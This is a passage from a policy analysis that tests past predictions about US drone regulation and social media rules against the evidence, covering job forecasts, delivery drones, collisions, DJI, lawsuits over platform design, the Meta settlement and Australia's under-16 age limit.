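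Part 107 lets anyone aged 16 or over fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for money after passing a written test and a security check. The drone must stay within sight and no more than 400 feet above the ground, or within 400 feet of a structure. It may not exceed 100 miles per hour, and the pilot needs permission to fly it in controlled airspace around airports. The original rule also required a waiver for flying at night or over people. Since 2021 pilots have been able to do both without a waiver if they and their drones meet certain conditions.

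A company still needs a waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight or to have one pilot control several drones at once. The FAA does not waive the sight rule for flights that carry other people's goods for pay, so most delivery companies need an air carrier certificate, as a small charter airline does. Part 107 also excludes drones of 55 pounds or more. Commercial operators must still ask for exemptions to fly them, under a power that Congress has extended to 2033, according to the FAA.

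### The forecast of 100,000 jobs

The industry's best-known prediction comes from its trade association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International. The association's 2013 study, *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States*, forecast 103,776 jobs by 2025 and $82.1 billion in economic activity from 2015 to 2025. According to FLYING Magazine's *UAS Trade Group Playing the ‘Jobs’ Card*, the association commissioned the study largely to counter bad publicity.

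The forecast first estimated sales, using telephone interviews with 30 industry experts and the rate at which Japanese farmers had adopted drones. It put sales in a mature market at 100,000 farm drones a year, with far fewer going to police, fire departments and all other buyers. It assumed that spending would double in the second year, grow by half in the third, and then rise by 5 percent a year. It calculated the number of direct jobs from wages and the cost of parts, then used an economic model to add jobs at suppliers and at the shops where all these workers would spend their pay. Those additions roughly doubled the total.

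| Year of open airspace | Year assumed | Direct jobs | All jobs | Economic impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2015 | 11,400 | 23,413 | $2.3 billion |
| 2nd | 2016 | 22,800 | 46,826 | $4.6 billion |
| 3rd | 2017 | 34,200 | 70,240 | $6.8 billion |
| 9th | 2023 | 45,831 | 94,128 | $9.2 billion |
| 11th | 2025 | 50,529 | 103,776 | $10.1 billion |

AUVSI also warned that each year of delay would cost the country more than $10 billion, or $27.6 million a day. That is its figure for 2025, the eleventh year. According to its table, the country would have missed only $2.3 billion in the first year of a delay. The larger figure makes sense if the whole schedule slips by a year, because the total through 2025 then loses its last and biggest year. But much of that activity would happen a year late rather than be lost.

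Direct jobs are the fairest check because they don't depend on the economic model. IBISWorld, a market research company, counts 9,254 people working in American drone manufacturing in 2025, less than a fifth of the 50,529 that AUVSI predicted. AUVSI included people who make parts, some of whom IBISWorld may miss, but IBISWorld's figure probably includes makers of military drones, whom AUVSI left out. The late start explains little of the gap, because even if we treat 2017 as the first year of open airspace, AUVSI's table gives 45,831 direct jobs for 2025.

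AUVSI's biggest mistake was about the farm market. In 2025 the FAA recorded 592 new crop-spraying drones of more than 55 pounds, down from 1,432 the year before. Farmers also use small camera drones, which are counted in the general commercial registry. Across all industries, that registry gained about 10,500 drones a month in 2025, or roughly 126,000 in the year. AUVSI therefore came close on the number of drones, but it had expected them to be American-made, and police drones to cost about as much as a squad car. Most of the drones Americans buy are imports, and many cost a few thousand dollars or less.

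Other comparisons are misleading. By the end of 2025 the FAA had issued 493,396 remote pilot certificates, nearly five times the number of jobs in the forecast, but a certificate isn't a job. In the agency's survey, people who flew commercially and had registered one or two drones reported an average of 69 working flights a year, at about 24 minutes each, or less than 28 hours in the air. IMARC Group's *United States Commercial Drones Market* values the American market at $9.1 billion in 2025, close to AUVSI's $10.1 billion, but the two figures measure different things. A market estimate can include sales of imported drones, while AUVSI counted the effects of building drones in the United States, including what factory workers spend on groceries.

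AUVSI also left out services, such as inspecting power lines or mapping building sites, which Drone Industry Insights describes as the dominant part of the world market. Total drone employment is therefore higher than the manufacturing figure, but probably still far below the forecast. The Commercial Drone Alliance's *Economic and Societal Benefits of Expanded Commercial Drone Operations* (2025) mentions only "thousands" of American jobs, even though the industry group had every reason to give a large number.

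The job forecast is *not borne out*. AUVSI could reply that the forecast assumed full integration, which the FAA says in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* that it is still working toward. Nobody can observe how many jobs an earlier or looser rule would have created, so the claim about the cost of delay is *undecidable*. The FAA was too optimistic as well. According to Airport Technology, it expected in 2018 that there would be 451,800 commercial drones by 2022, but the registry held only 424,516 active ones at the end of 2025.

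### Amazon's delivery drones

On December 1, 2013, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, showed the CBS program *60 Minutes* a drone meant to deliver packages of up to five pounds within half an hour. He said that FAA rules could not arrive before 2015 and that even that date was a little optimistic. He guessed that deliveries might start in four or five years, which meant by about the end of 2018.

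In March 2015, Amazon vice president Paul Misener told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that the design was already obsolete. He added that no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two to begin testing.

Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in December 2016 in Britain, one of the countries that moved faster. It cut back its British drone team in 2021 without having opened a regular service, which suggests that American rules were not the main obstacle. In the United States, Amazon received its air carrier certificate in August 2020 but did not begin deliveries to customers until December 2022, in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas. By May 2023 it had completed about 100. In early 2025 it suspended flights for about two months to fix a problem with how its drones measured altitude.

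The rules still restricted Amazon after it got its certificate in 2020. The FAA did not let it fly drones beyond the operator's sight without observers on the ground until May 2024. Long-distance delivery was already technically possible, since another American company, Zipline, had started flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 with the government's support. But Rwandan hospitals needed blood urgently and poor roads slowed trucks, while American suburbs already have delivery vans. Bezos's date is *not borne out* for American customers. Amazon's complaint is *partly borne out*, because the FAA did delay its tests and limit its flights, but Amazon took more than two years to start deliveries after getting its certificate.

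The FAA is now writing a general rule, called Part 108, for flight beyond visual line of sight. Congress gave the agency until September 2024 to propose the rule, but the proposal didn't come out until August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version is due on December 7, 2026, and was still under White House review on December 3. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects such a rule to help with emergency response, inspections and delivery if the FAA gets the safety design right. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call it a starting point for operating on a commercial scale. They may be right to be cautious, since Part 107 opened the airspace but didn't produce the industry that AUVSI had predicted.

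### Sightings and collisions

Pilots' main fear was that a drone would hit an aircraft. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Investigators rarely find the drone or its operator, and a pilot passing at high speed can mistake a bird or balloon for a drone, so a report doesn't establish that a drone was there. Supporters of stricter rules still often cite these sightings as near misses.

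Two groups reviewed many of the same early reports and reached very different totals. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, examined 764 reports in 2015 and found that only 27 explicitly described a near miss. Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone used a broader definition, based on distance and apparent danger, and counted 327 "close encounters" among 921 incidents. But the pilot had swerved to avoid a drone in only 28 of the center's cases.

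Confirmed collisions are much rarer. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone struck an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The operator was about two and a half miles away and could not see either aircraft. The helicopter landed safely with minor damage. In January 2025 a drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles during the Palisades Fire, putting the plane out of service for several days. Neither collision hurt anyone. Both operators had flown their drones into restricted airspace and lost sight of them, so a stricter rule for companies that were already following the law would not have prevented either collision.

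Drones have also injured people on the ground. One knocked a woman unconscious at a Seattle parade in 2015, and its operator went to jail. In December 2024, drones fell into the crowd at a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, even though the FAA had approved the show. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery.

The prediction of collisions and injuries is *partly borne out*. Both happened, but not a disaster on the scale the sightings seemed to suggest. Whether the rules prevented one is *undecidable*. Most commercial drones fly low and away from airports, as Part 107 requires, but we don't know how many operators would have done so without the rule.

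Part 108 will let more drones fly out of their operators' sight, so its safety record could differ. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except around airports and in busy airspace. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for keeping drones and crewed aircraft apart.

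### Did American rules hand the market to China?

Opponents of the ban predicted that the drone industry would develop abroad, and it did. The FAA estimates that China controls roughly 90 percent of the global commercial drone market. CSET's *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* describes that market as dominated by low-cost drones with both civilian and military uses. The largest maker is DJI, based in Shenzhen, China. People who blame American rules for this argue that the FAA denied American manufacturers a home market while DJI was growing.

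The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. DJI became dominant by selling camera drones to consumers, starting with the Phantom in 2013, and American hobbyists could legally fly such drones throughout the FAA's ban on commercial flights. DJI's main American rival, 3D Robotics of California, competed for the same customers. It released the $1,000 Solo drone in 2015, but the camera stabilizer arrived late, some units had trouble with satellite navigation, and DJI cut its prices. 3D Robotics stopped making drones in 2016.

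The California camera maker GoPro tried next, launching its Karma drone in 2016, after Part 107 had taken effect. It had to recall the drone within weeks because some units lost power in flight. When GoPro left the business in January 2018, it blamed tough competition and a "hostile regulatory environment" in Europe and the United States. Regulation may have reduced the number of customers, but DJI faced the same American rules and kept selling. Many American companies with commercial exemptions flew DJI drones, so DJI had also lost sales because of the ban.

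The claim that American rules gave China the market is *not borne out* for consumer drones, where DJI first took the lead. The claim is more plausible for specialized commercial drones, but still *undecidable*. An earlier rule might have brought their American makers more customers and investment, but DJI might have won those customers too.

The United States now restricts foreign drones directly. In December 2025 the FCC, which must approve devices that use radio, stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, with some exceptions. Americans may still buy and fly the models it had already approved. The Pentagon also lists DJI as a Chinese military company and may not contract with it. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that an appeals court in August 2026 ordered a lower court to reconsider that listing. DJI stays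 on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, and starting in 2027 the Pentagon also may not buy listed companies' products through third parties.

These restrictions are meant partly to help American manufacturers, but customers may pay higher prices as a result. Imports of Chinese drones over 55 pounds fell from 3,765 in 2024 to 894 in 2025, before the FCC acted, and the FAA attributes the decline to American policy and legislation. It also reports that higher prices for small drones are discouraging hobbyists and slowing demand from professionals. Most American manufacturers still depend on Chinese suppliers for parts such as batteries and motors, although AUVSI assumed in 2013 that they could buy every part in the United States.

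### Privacy and *Singer v. City of Newton*

The FAA left privacy out of Part 107. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued to force the agency to write privacy rules and lost, which left those rules mostly to the states. In 2013, Florida began requiring police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance, and Texas restricted drone photography of private property. In 2015, California extended its privacy law to people who enter the airspace above someone's land to record private activities.

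The prediction that drones would invade people's privacy is *partly borne out*. In 2017 prosecutors in Utah charged a couple with using a drone to film people through bedroom and bathroom windows. A Michigan township that suspected a zoning violation hired a drone operator to photograph a family's property without a warrant. The state's highest court ruled in 2024 that the township could use the pictures in its civil case even if taking them was an illegal search. These cases don't show how often such spying happens, since people may never notice a drone that is filming them. Privacy laws can also restrict useful photography. Journalists challenged the Texas law as a violation of free speech and won in a trial court, but an appeals court upheld it in 2023.

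Cities also wrote drone rules, which raised the question of how far federal aviation law preempts local rules. Newton, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in December 2016, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Michael Singer, a resident who had an FAA certificate and several drones, challenged four parts of it in federal court. AUVSI, which had warned in its 2013 forecast that restrictive states would lose jobs to other states, filed a brief in the case with another trade group.

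Singer argued first that federal law left no room for local drone rules. Young (2017), in *Singer v. City of Newton*, rejected that argument because the FAA had said that land use, zoning, privacy, trespass and police operations were generally matters for states and cities. The judge then found that all four provisions conflicted with federal law and struck them down.

- Newton required owners to register their drones with the city. The FAA had declared federal registration the only kind allowed unless it approved another, and Newton had not asked.
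- The city banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission, and flights at any height over city land without the city's. The FAA told most drones to stay below 400 feet, so together these two provisions left almost nowhere to fly without a landowner's consent. The judge called this essentially a ban, when Congress had ordered the FAA to integrate drones.
- It also banned flight beyond the operator's sight. Federal rules let a second person watch the drone in some circumstances and let the FAA grant waivers, but Newton's rule had no such exceptions.

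The rest of the ordinance, including its bans on using drones for surveillance or to intrude where people reasonably expect privacy, stayed in force. Singer had not challenged it, so the judge did not rule on whether those provisions were valid. He told Newton it could redraft the provisions he had struck down.

Federal law was a ceiling on registration and flight rules, even though Congress had not expressly preempted Newton's ordinance. Privacy stayed largely with the states and cities, which could target the operator's conduct instead of the flight. *Singer* is one trial judge's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also didn't settle how low a drone may fly over someone's backyard before the owner can sue for trespass.

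## Social media: no general US statute, then lawsuits, state laws and age limits

Congress has never passed a general law on social media. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) limits the data companies may collect from children under 13, and later statutes dealt with narrower problems such as sex trafficking and TikTok's Chinese ownership. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

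Social media therefore developed under something close to the policy Thierer recommends, in which companies release products without asking permission and the law addresses injuries afterward. But that policy depends on injured people being able to sue, and Section 230 blocked most of their suits. For years, American users had few rules protecting them and little chance of compensation if they were harmed.

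### What companies and critics predicted

Companies said for years that they could not reliably tell how old their users were. In March 2011 Mozelle Thompson, a privacy adviser to Facebook, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company removed about 20,000 underage users a day and that some children still got in by lying about their age. Two months later Consumer Reports estimated that 7.5 million children under 13 were on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2021 that phones should check ages, since a parent could enter a child's age once instead of proving it to every app.

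Mosseri also proposed that an industry body set standards for age checks and parental controls. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, answered that the time for self-policing was over. The industry's other common argument was that rules would protect the biggest companies from competition. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made this argument in April 2018, telling Congress that a company with Facebook's resources could easily comply with rules that a start-up might find difficult.

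Critics made several predictions early enough that they can now be checked. In August 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California released a Facebook quiz that showed people that whoever made a quiz could read their profiles and their friends' profiles. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned in the *New Republic* in June 2014 that Facebook could swing an election without anyone finding out. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics told doctors about "Facebook depression," and in September 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge wrote in *The Atlantic* that the generation raised on smartphones was on the brink of the worst mental-health crisis in decades.

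### Privacy and elections

The warning about quizzes proved accurate. In 2014 an academic's personality quiz collected data on up to 87 million people, including the roughly 270,000 who installed it and their friends, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook was already under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, not to mislead users about privacy. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

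The affair was still costing the company money in 2026. In September a New Mexico jury found that Meta, as Facebook's parent is now called, had willfully lied 26 times about privacy and other matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). The prediction about privacy is *borne out*. The companies' claim that they could regulate themselves is *not borne out* on privacy, since Facebook broke its promises to users and a regulator.

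Zittrain based his warning on an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections. A reminder to vote that showed users which of their friends had already voted produced roughly 340,000 extra votes. A company could in principle send such reminders only to one party's supporters, though nobody has shown that Facebook did this. In a later experiment, researchers working with Meta paid users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election and found little or no effect on turnout or polarization. That experiment tested ordinary use rather than deliberate manipulation. Zittrain described manipulation that outsiders could not detect, which makes his prediction *undecidable*.

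### Does social media harm young people?

American teenagers became unhappier. In the federal government's survey of high school students, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 41 percent in 2017 and 57 percent in 2021, then slipped to 53 percent in 2023. The dispute is over how much social media contributed to the increase.

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that childhood changed between 2010 and 2015, when teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones and lost sleep, attention and time with friends as a result. He recommends keeping children off social media until 16. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* the same year that the research does not support his account. She argues that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, and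 that studies following the same young people over time find little sign that social media makes them much unhappier.

Most of the evidence is correlational. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analyzed surveys of 355,358 British and American adolescents. They ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways, because the choice of questions and controls can change the result. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. Haidt and Twenge object that this average combines boys with girls and television with Instagram. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at around 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2 to 4 percent of the variation. That still leaves almost all of the variation unexplained, and a correlation can't show whether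 social media lowers girls' well-being or girls with lower well-being use it more.

Age seems to matter as well. A 2022 study by Orben and colleagues, *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, followed about 17,000 young people in Britain. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and again in both sexes at 19.

The best natural experiment comes from Facebook's first two years, when it opened to colleges in stages, starting with Harvard in February 2004. Some students therefore had access while similar students elsewhere did not. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) matched the opening dates to a national survey of students' health and compared changes at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened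 an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. They estimated that this was 22 percent of the effect of losing a job.

This design captures effects that experiments on individuals miss, because Facebook reached a whole campus at once and changed life even for students who didn't join. The finding makes it hard to maintain that there is no causal evidence of harm, as Zuckerberg suggested when he told senators in January 2024 that research had not shown a causal link. But the students were mostly 18 or older and used a website without today's recommendation software, usually on a computer, so the finding doesn't show how TikTok affects a 12-year-old.

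Researchers have also paid people to quit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues had American adults deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who stayed on. In the much larger 2020 election experiment, with about 35,000 people, mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who quit Facebook and 0.04 for those who quit Instagram. The Instagram gain came mainly from women under 25.

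Researchers who have reviewed such experiments disagree about whether the average effect is real. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of 0.088, which was not significantly different from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch responded that Ferguson had mixed experiments lasting a day, when people may feel withdrawal, with experiments lasting weeks. In 2025, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues reviewed ten studies of people who gave up social media and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

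Meta's internal research points toward harm, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from asking girls who already had body image issues how they thought Instagram affected them. Facebook pointed out that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a stronger test, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and says that participants' expectations had biased the results. That objection is fair, and it applies to any experiment in which people know they have quit, including the published ones.

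The campus study and the main deactivation experiments all found average effects below a tenth of a standard deviation, so the estimates differ less than the rhetoric does. People disagree about what these small averages mean. They could hide serious harm to a minority, and a small effect on tens of millions of teenagers is a large public-health problem. But something else could also have driven most of the rise in distress. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that research had not shown social media to cause changes in adolescents' health across the population. The prediction that social media would harm young people is *partly borne out*, because the better studies mostly point to some harm, but not enough to explain the crisis Twenge described. How much of the rise in teenage unhappiness social media caused is *undecidable* for now.

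### What the YouTube settlement cost

COPPA is a rare case of a rule whose cost has been measured. It requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. In 2013 the FTC extended "personal data" to include the identifying codes that advertisers use to track people across the internet. Consent is so hard for a free service to get that, in practice, the law bans personalized advertising on material for children.

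YouTube ignored the children's privacy law, COPPA, for years. It told toy makers that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11," while telling the people who supplied its videos that it had no users under 13, according to Inside Privacy. Advocacy groups complained to the FTC in 2018, and in September 2019 YouTube's owner paid $170 million to settle the case. From January 1, 2020, YouTube stopped personalized advertising on videos made for children and turned off comments, playlists, notifications and other features on those videos worldwide. Creators called the change the "COPPAcalypse" because they expected it to ruin them.

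Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, tested that prediction on 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared changes at children's channels with changes at general-audience channels, which the settlement did not affect. Children's channels released 18 percent fewer videos than they otherwise would have, and their views fell by 20 percent. Channels that had made both kinds of video shifted toward general-audience videos.

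Quality also fell. The final version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that the share of original material dropped by 9 percent, as creators reused old footage, and that manual captions dropped by 28 percent. Small channels lost the most, while the largest quarter had no significant loss of views, so viewing became more concentrated.

The main results held up fairly well as the research developed. A 2023 draft estimated that videos fell by 13 percent and views by 22 percent, according to the Program on Economics & Privacy's *New Publication* (2023). The pandemic complicates these estimates because it kept children at home for much of 2020 and could have changed their viewing more than adults'. Creators who moved into general-audience videos also began competing with the creators already there, which makes that group a slightly imperfect comparison.

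A bigger difficulty is that these losses resulted from YouTube's response to the law, and the law itself may not have made them necessary. The company removed advertising and features together, so Johnson and colleagues cannot tell which change caused the losses, and they note that removing all personalization may go beyond what COPPA requires. The Center for Digital Democracy, one of the groups behind the complaint, accused Google of arranging its compliance so that independent creators bore the consequences of Google's violation. The study also doesn't put a value on children's privacy or on the videos that creators didn't make.

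The prediction that privacy rules would reduce free material for children is *borne out*, though children's YouTube survived. The prediction that rules entrench the largest firms is *partly borne out*. Large channels gained on small ones, but they all use the same platform, and the settlement offers no evidence on whether YouTube gained on its rivals. Europe's 2018 privacy law offers some evidence about rival firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies by 15 percent just after the law took effect and kept the big ones, especially Google. The market became 17 percent more concentrated, but the change faded within the year.

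### Suing over design

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men overcame Section 230 with a claim that did not depend on what any user said. Snapchat had a "speed filter" that printed a user's current speed on a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. In 2017, the two men were riding in a friend's car in Wisconsin when it reached 123 miles per hour. One of the two used the filter shortly before the car hit a tree, killing all three.

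A trial judge dismissed the parents' suit under Section 230, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived it. The court reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, not as the publisher of a message. Snap could have made the product safer by removing the filter, without checking or deleting any posts.

States and thousands of families and school districts then sued over other features. Judges had to decide whether each feature was a product or a way of publishing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, ruled in November 2023 that plaintiffs could sue over weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that are hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of default time limits or nighttime blocks, because the changes plaintiffs wanted would restrict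 when a service publishes other people's material.

The first of these cases to reach a jury was tried in Los Angeles County Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and avoided blaming particular videos. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

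The verdict doesn't settle whether social media harms people in general, because the jurors decided only whether a product harmed one woman, who may have been unusually vulnerable. The appeals court could also decide that autoplay is part of publishing, in which case it could overturn the award under Section 230 and weaken the other pending cases.

Companies have since avoided a second verdict in Los Angeles. The plaintiff in the next case settled with three companies and dropped her claims against Meta. Meta and then Snap settled the following case during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). In New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of failing to protect children from predators, a jury set a penalty of $375 million in March 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). The total later reached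 $942 million.

The largest settlement followed a week of testimony in Oakland. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Only $12.19 billion of the $17.1 billion is certain, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta owes the rest only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms and pay too. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the total of about $18 billion is about 9 percent of its 2025 revenue. Florida, whose attorney general called the sum "peanuts," did not join.

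The changes to the product may matter more than the money. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide the number of likes, silence most notifications during school, improve its age checks and pay for an independent auditor. Meta (2026) adds that private messages are exempt from the limits so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family.

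The settlement includes default time limits and nighttime blocks, which Gonzalez Rogers had said in 2023 that plaintiffs couldn't demand because of Section 230. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports a related objection, that some of the terms would violate the Constitution if a law or court order imposed them. A company can agree to terms that a state can't force on it. The states thus got something close to a national rule for one company without an act of Congress, but they did it through the threat of enormous damages, with no vote and little public debate over the details.

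### State laws and the suits against them

States also passed laws, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged many of them. It argued mainly that the laws violated free speech rights. It said that making every visitor prove their age burdens adults, who may not want to show identification to read or post, and restricts teenagers, who also have speech rights.

State laws limiting minors' use of social media had mixed results in court. Federal judges struck down an Arkansas law that required age checks and parental consent, and blocked similar laws in Ohio, Utah and Georgia. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while a challenge continued, even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. That September the Ninth Circuit left in place most of a California law restricting "addictive" feeds for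 minors, and in November another appeals court let Florida begin enforcing its ban on accounts for children under 14.

Federal preemption played a smaller part than one might expect. COPPA bars states from imposing inconsistent liability, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* that families could sue under state law over conduct that COPPA also forbids. Companies are right that state laws form a patchwork, since the age at which a child may open an account without a parent differs among states. Much of that patchwork comes from courts upholding some laws and blocking others, and a federal age limit would face the same constitutional challenge.

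### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further than any American state. Since December 10, 2025, major platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator considers ten services to be covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

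The first official figure came from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Its *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* reported that companies had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts within days. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and some of the accounts were probably dormant.

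Children's own answers suggest a smaller effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed families just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Many children watch without an account, and the share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

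Most of the failure came from weak age checks rather than children's skill at evading them. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrong. While 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over, few used a VPN, which hides a user's location. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* found that some platforms let children repeat the same age test until they passed.

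AEI, an American research organization that favors free markets, argues that every available age check either can be evaded by children or makes mistakes near the cutoff. The survey supports part of that, but a company's failure to run a check isn't evidence that age checks don't work. The industry's claim that the checks are unworkable is *partly borne out*, since they make errors, though companies have used them to remove millions of accounts. The verdict could change as enforcement tightens. In October 2026, the Australian government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*).

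Three months after the law took effect, eSafety found little change in children's well-being, their offline activities or arguments at home. Children reported using messaging apps and online games more often. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent, which may mean children were hiding it. The law did start to change what children see as normal, as the share who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 percent.

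These results compare the same country before and after, without a comparison group, and the two surveys took place at different points in the school year. Three months is also too short to judge effects on mental health, especially when so few children stopped using the platforms. If well-being doesn't improve, it will be hard to tell whether that is because social media wasn't causing the problem or because so many children kept using it.

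### Did waiting make correction harder?

Opponents of early rules often say that lawmakers can add them later, once the harm is clear. Social media is a good test of that claim because lawmakers waited so long. Fifteen years passed between the pediatricians' warning about "Facebook depression" and the Meta settlement.

The companies were able to change quickly. They restricted 4.7 million Australian accounts within days, and Meta promised American states a redesign within months. Neither change required new technology on the scale needed to clean up the exhaust of millions of cars already on the road. In that narrow sense, the evidence supports the claim that rules can come later.

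Habit is a bigger obstacle to late regulation than engineering is. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for a month while their classmates stayed on it. The average was $59. But the students would on average have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, quit for a month. Many of them used TikTok because everyone else did, and no student could change that alone. A rule adopted before the whole class had joined would not have had to get them all to quit together.

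Waiting to regulate also made the effects of social media harder to study. Once nearly every teenager uses it, researchers have few similar non-users to compare them with, which is why the best natural experiment still dates from 2004 to 2006. Companies held better data but had little reason to publish results that might help someone sue them. The Meta settlement will create a research foundation with access to data from users who consent, and regulators could have demanded something like it a decade earlier.

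Two comparisons would help show whether regulating late did harm in itself. The first is between Australian children who lost their accounts and those who reach 13 or 14 without ever having had one. If the younger group stays off in much larger numbers and is no worse off for it, an earlier rule would probably have been easier to enforce. The second is between teenagers covered by the Meta settlement and those in Florida, New Mexico and Canada, where it does not apply. Florida's own law and the New Mexico case complicate that comparison, but Canada has many teenagers who use the same apps.

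Neither comparison can show how the delay affected people who were teenagers in the 2010s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts late regulation if the damage is reversible, but people cannot repeat their adolescence. It is impossible to determine whether the delay did them lasting harm, because the size of the original harm is still in dispute and almost none of them grew up without social media.

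## What happened when Congress replaced state rules, and when it did not

States wrote many of the rules for drones and social media because Congress had not, and companies operating nationwide complained of a patchwork of state laws. The cost of a patchwork depends more on whether a company can meet all the laws with one product or procedure than on how many laws there are.

Five disputes help test the complaint. Congress preempted state taxes on internet access, state laws against unwanted email, and Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food. It did not preempt state privacy laws or state sales taxes on online purchases.

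### Internet access taxes: a three-year ban that became permanent

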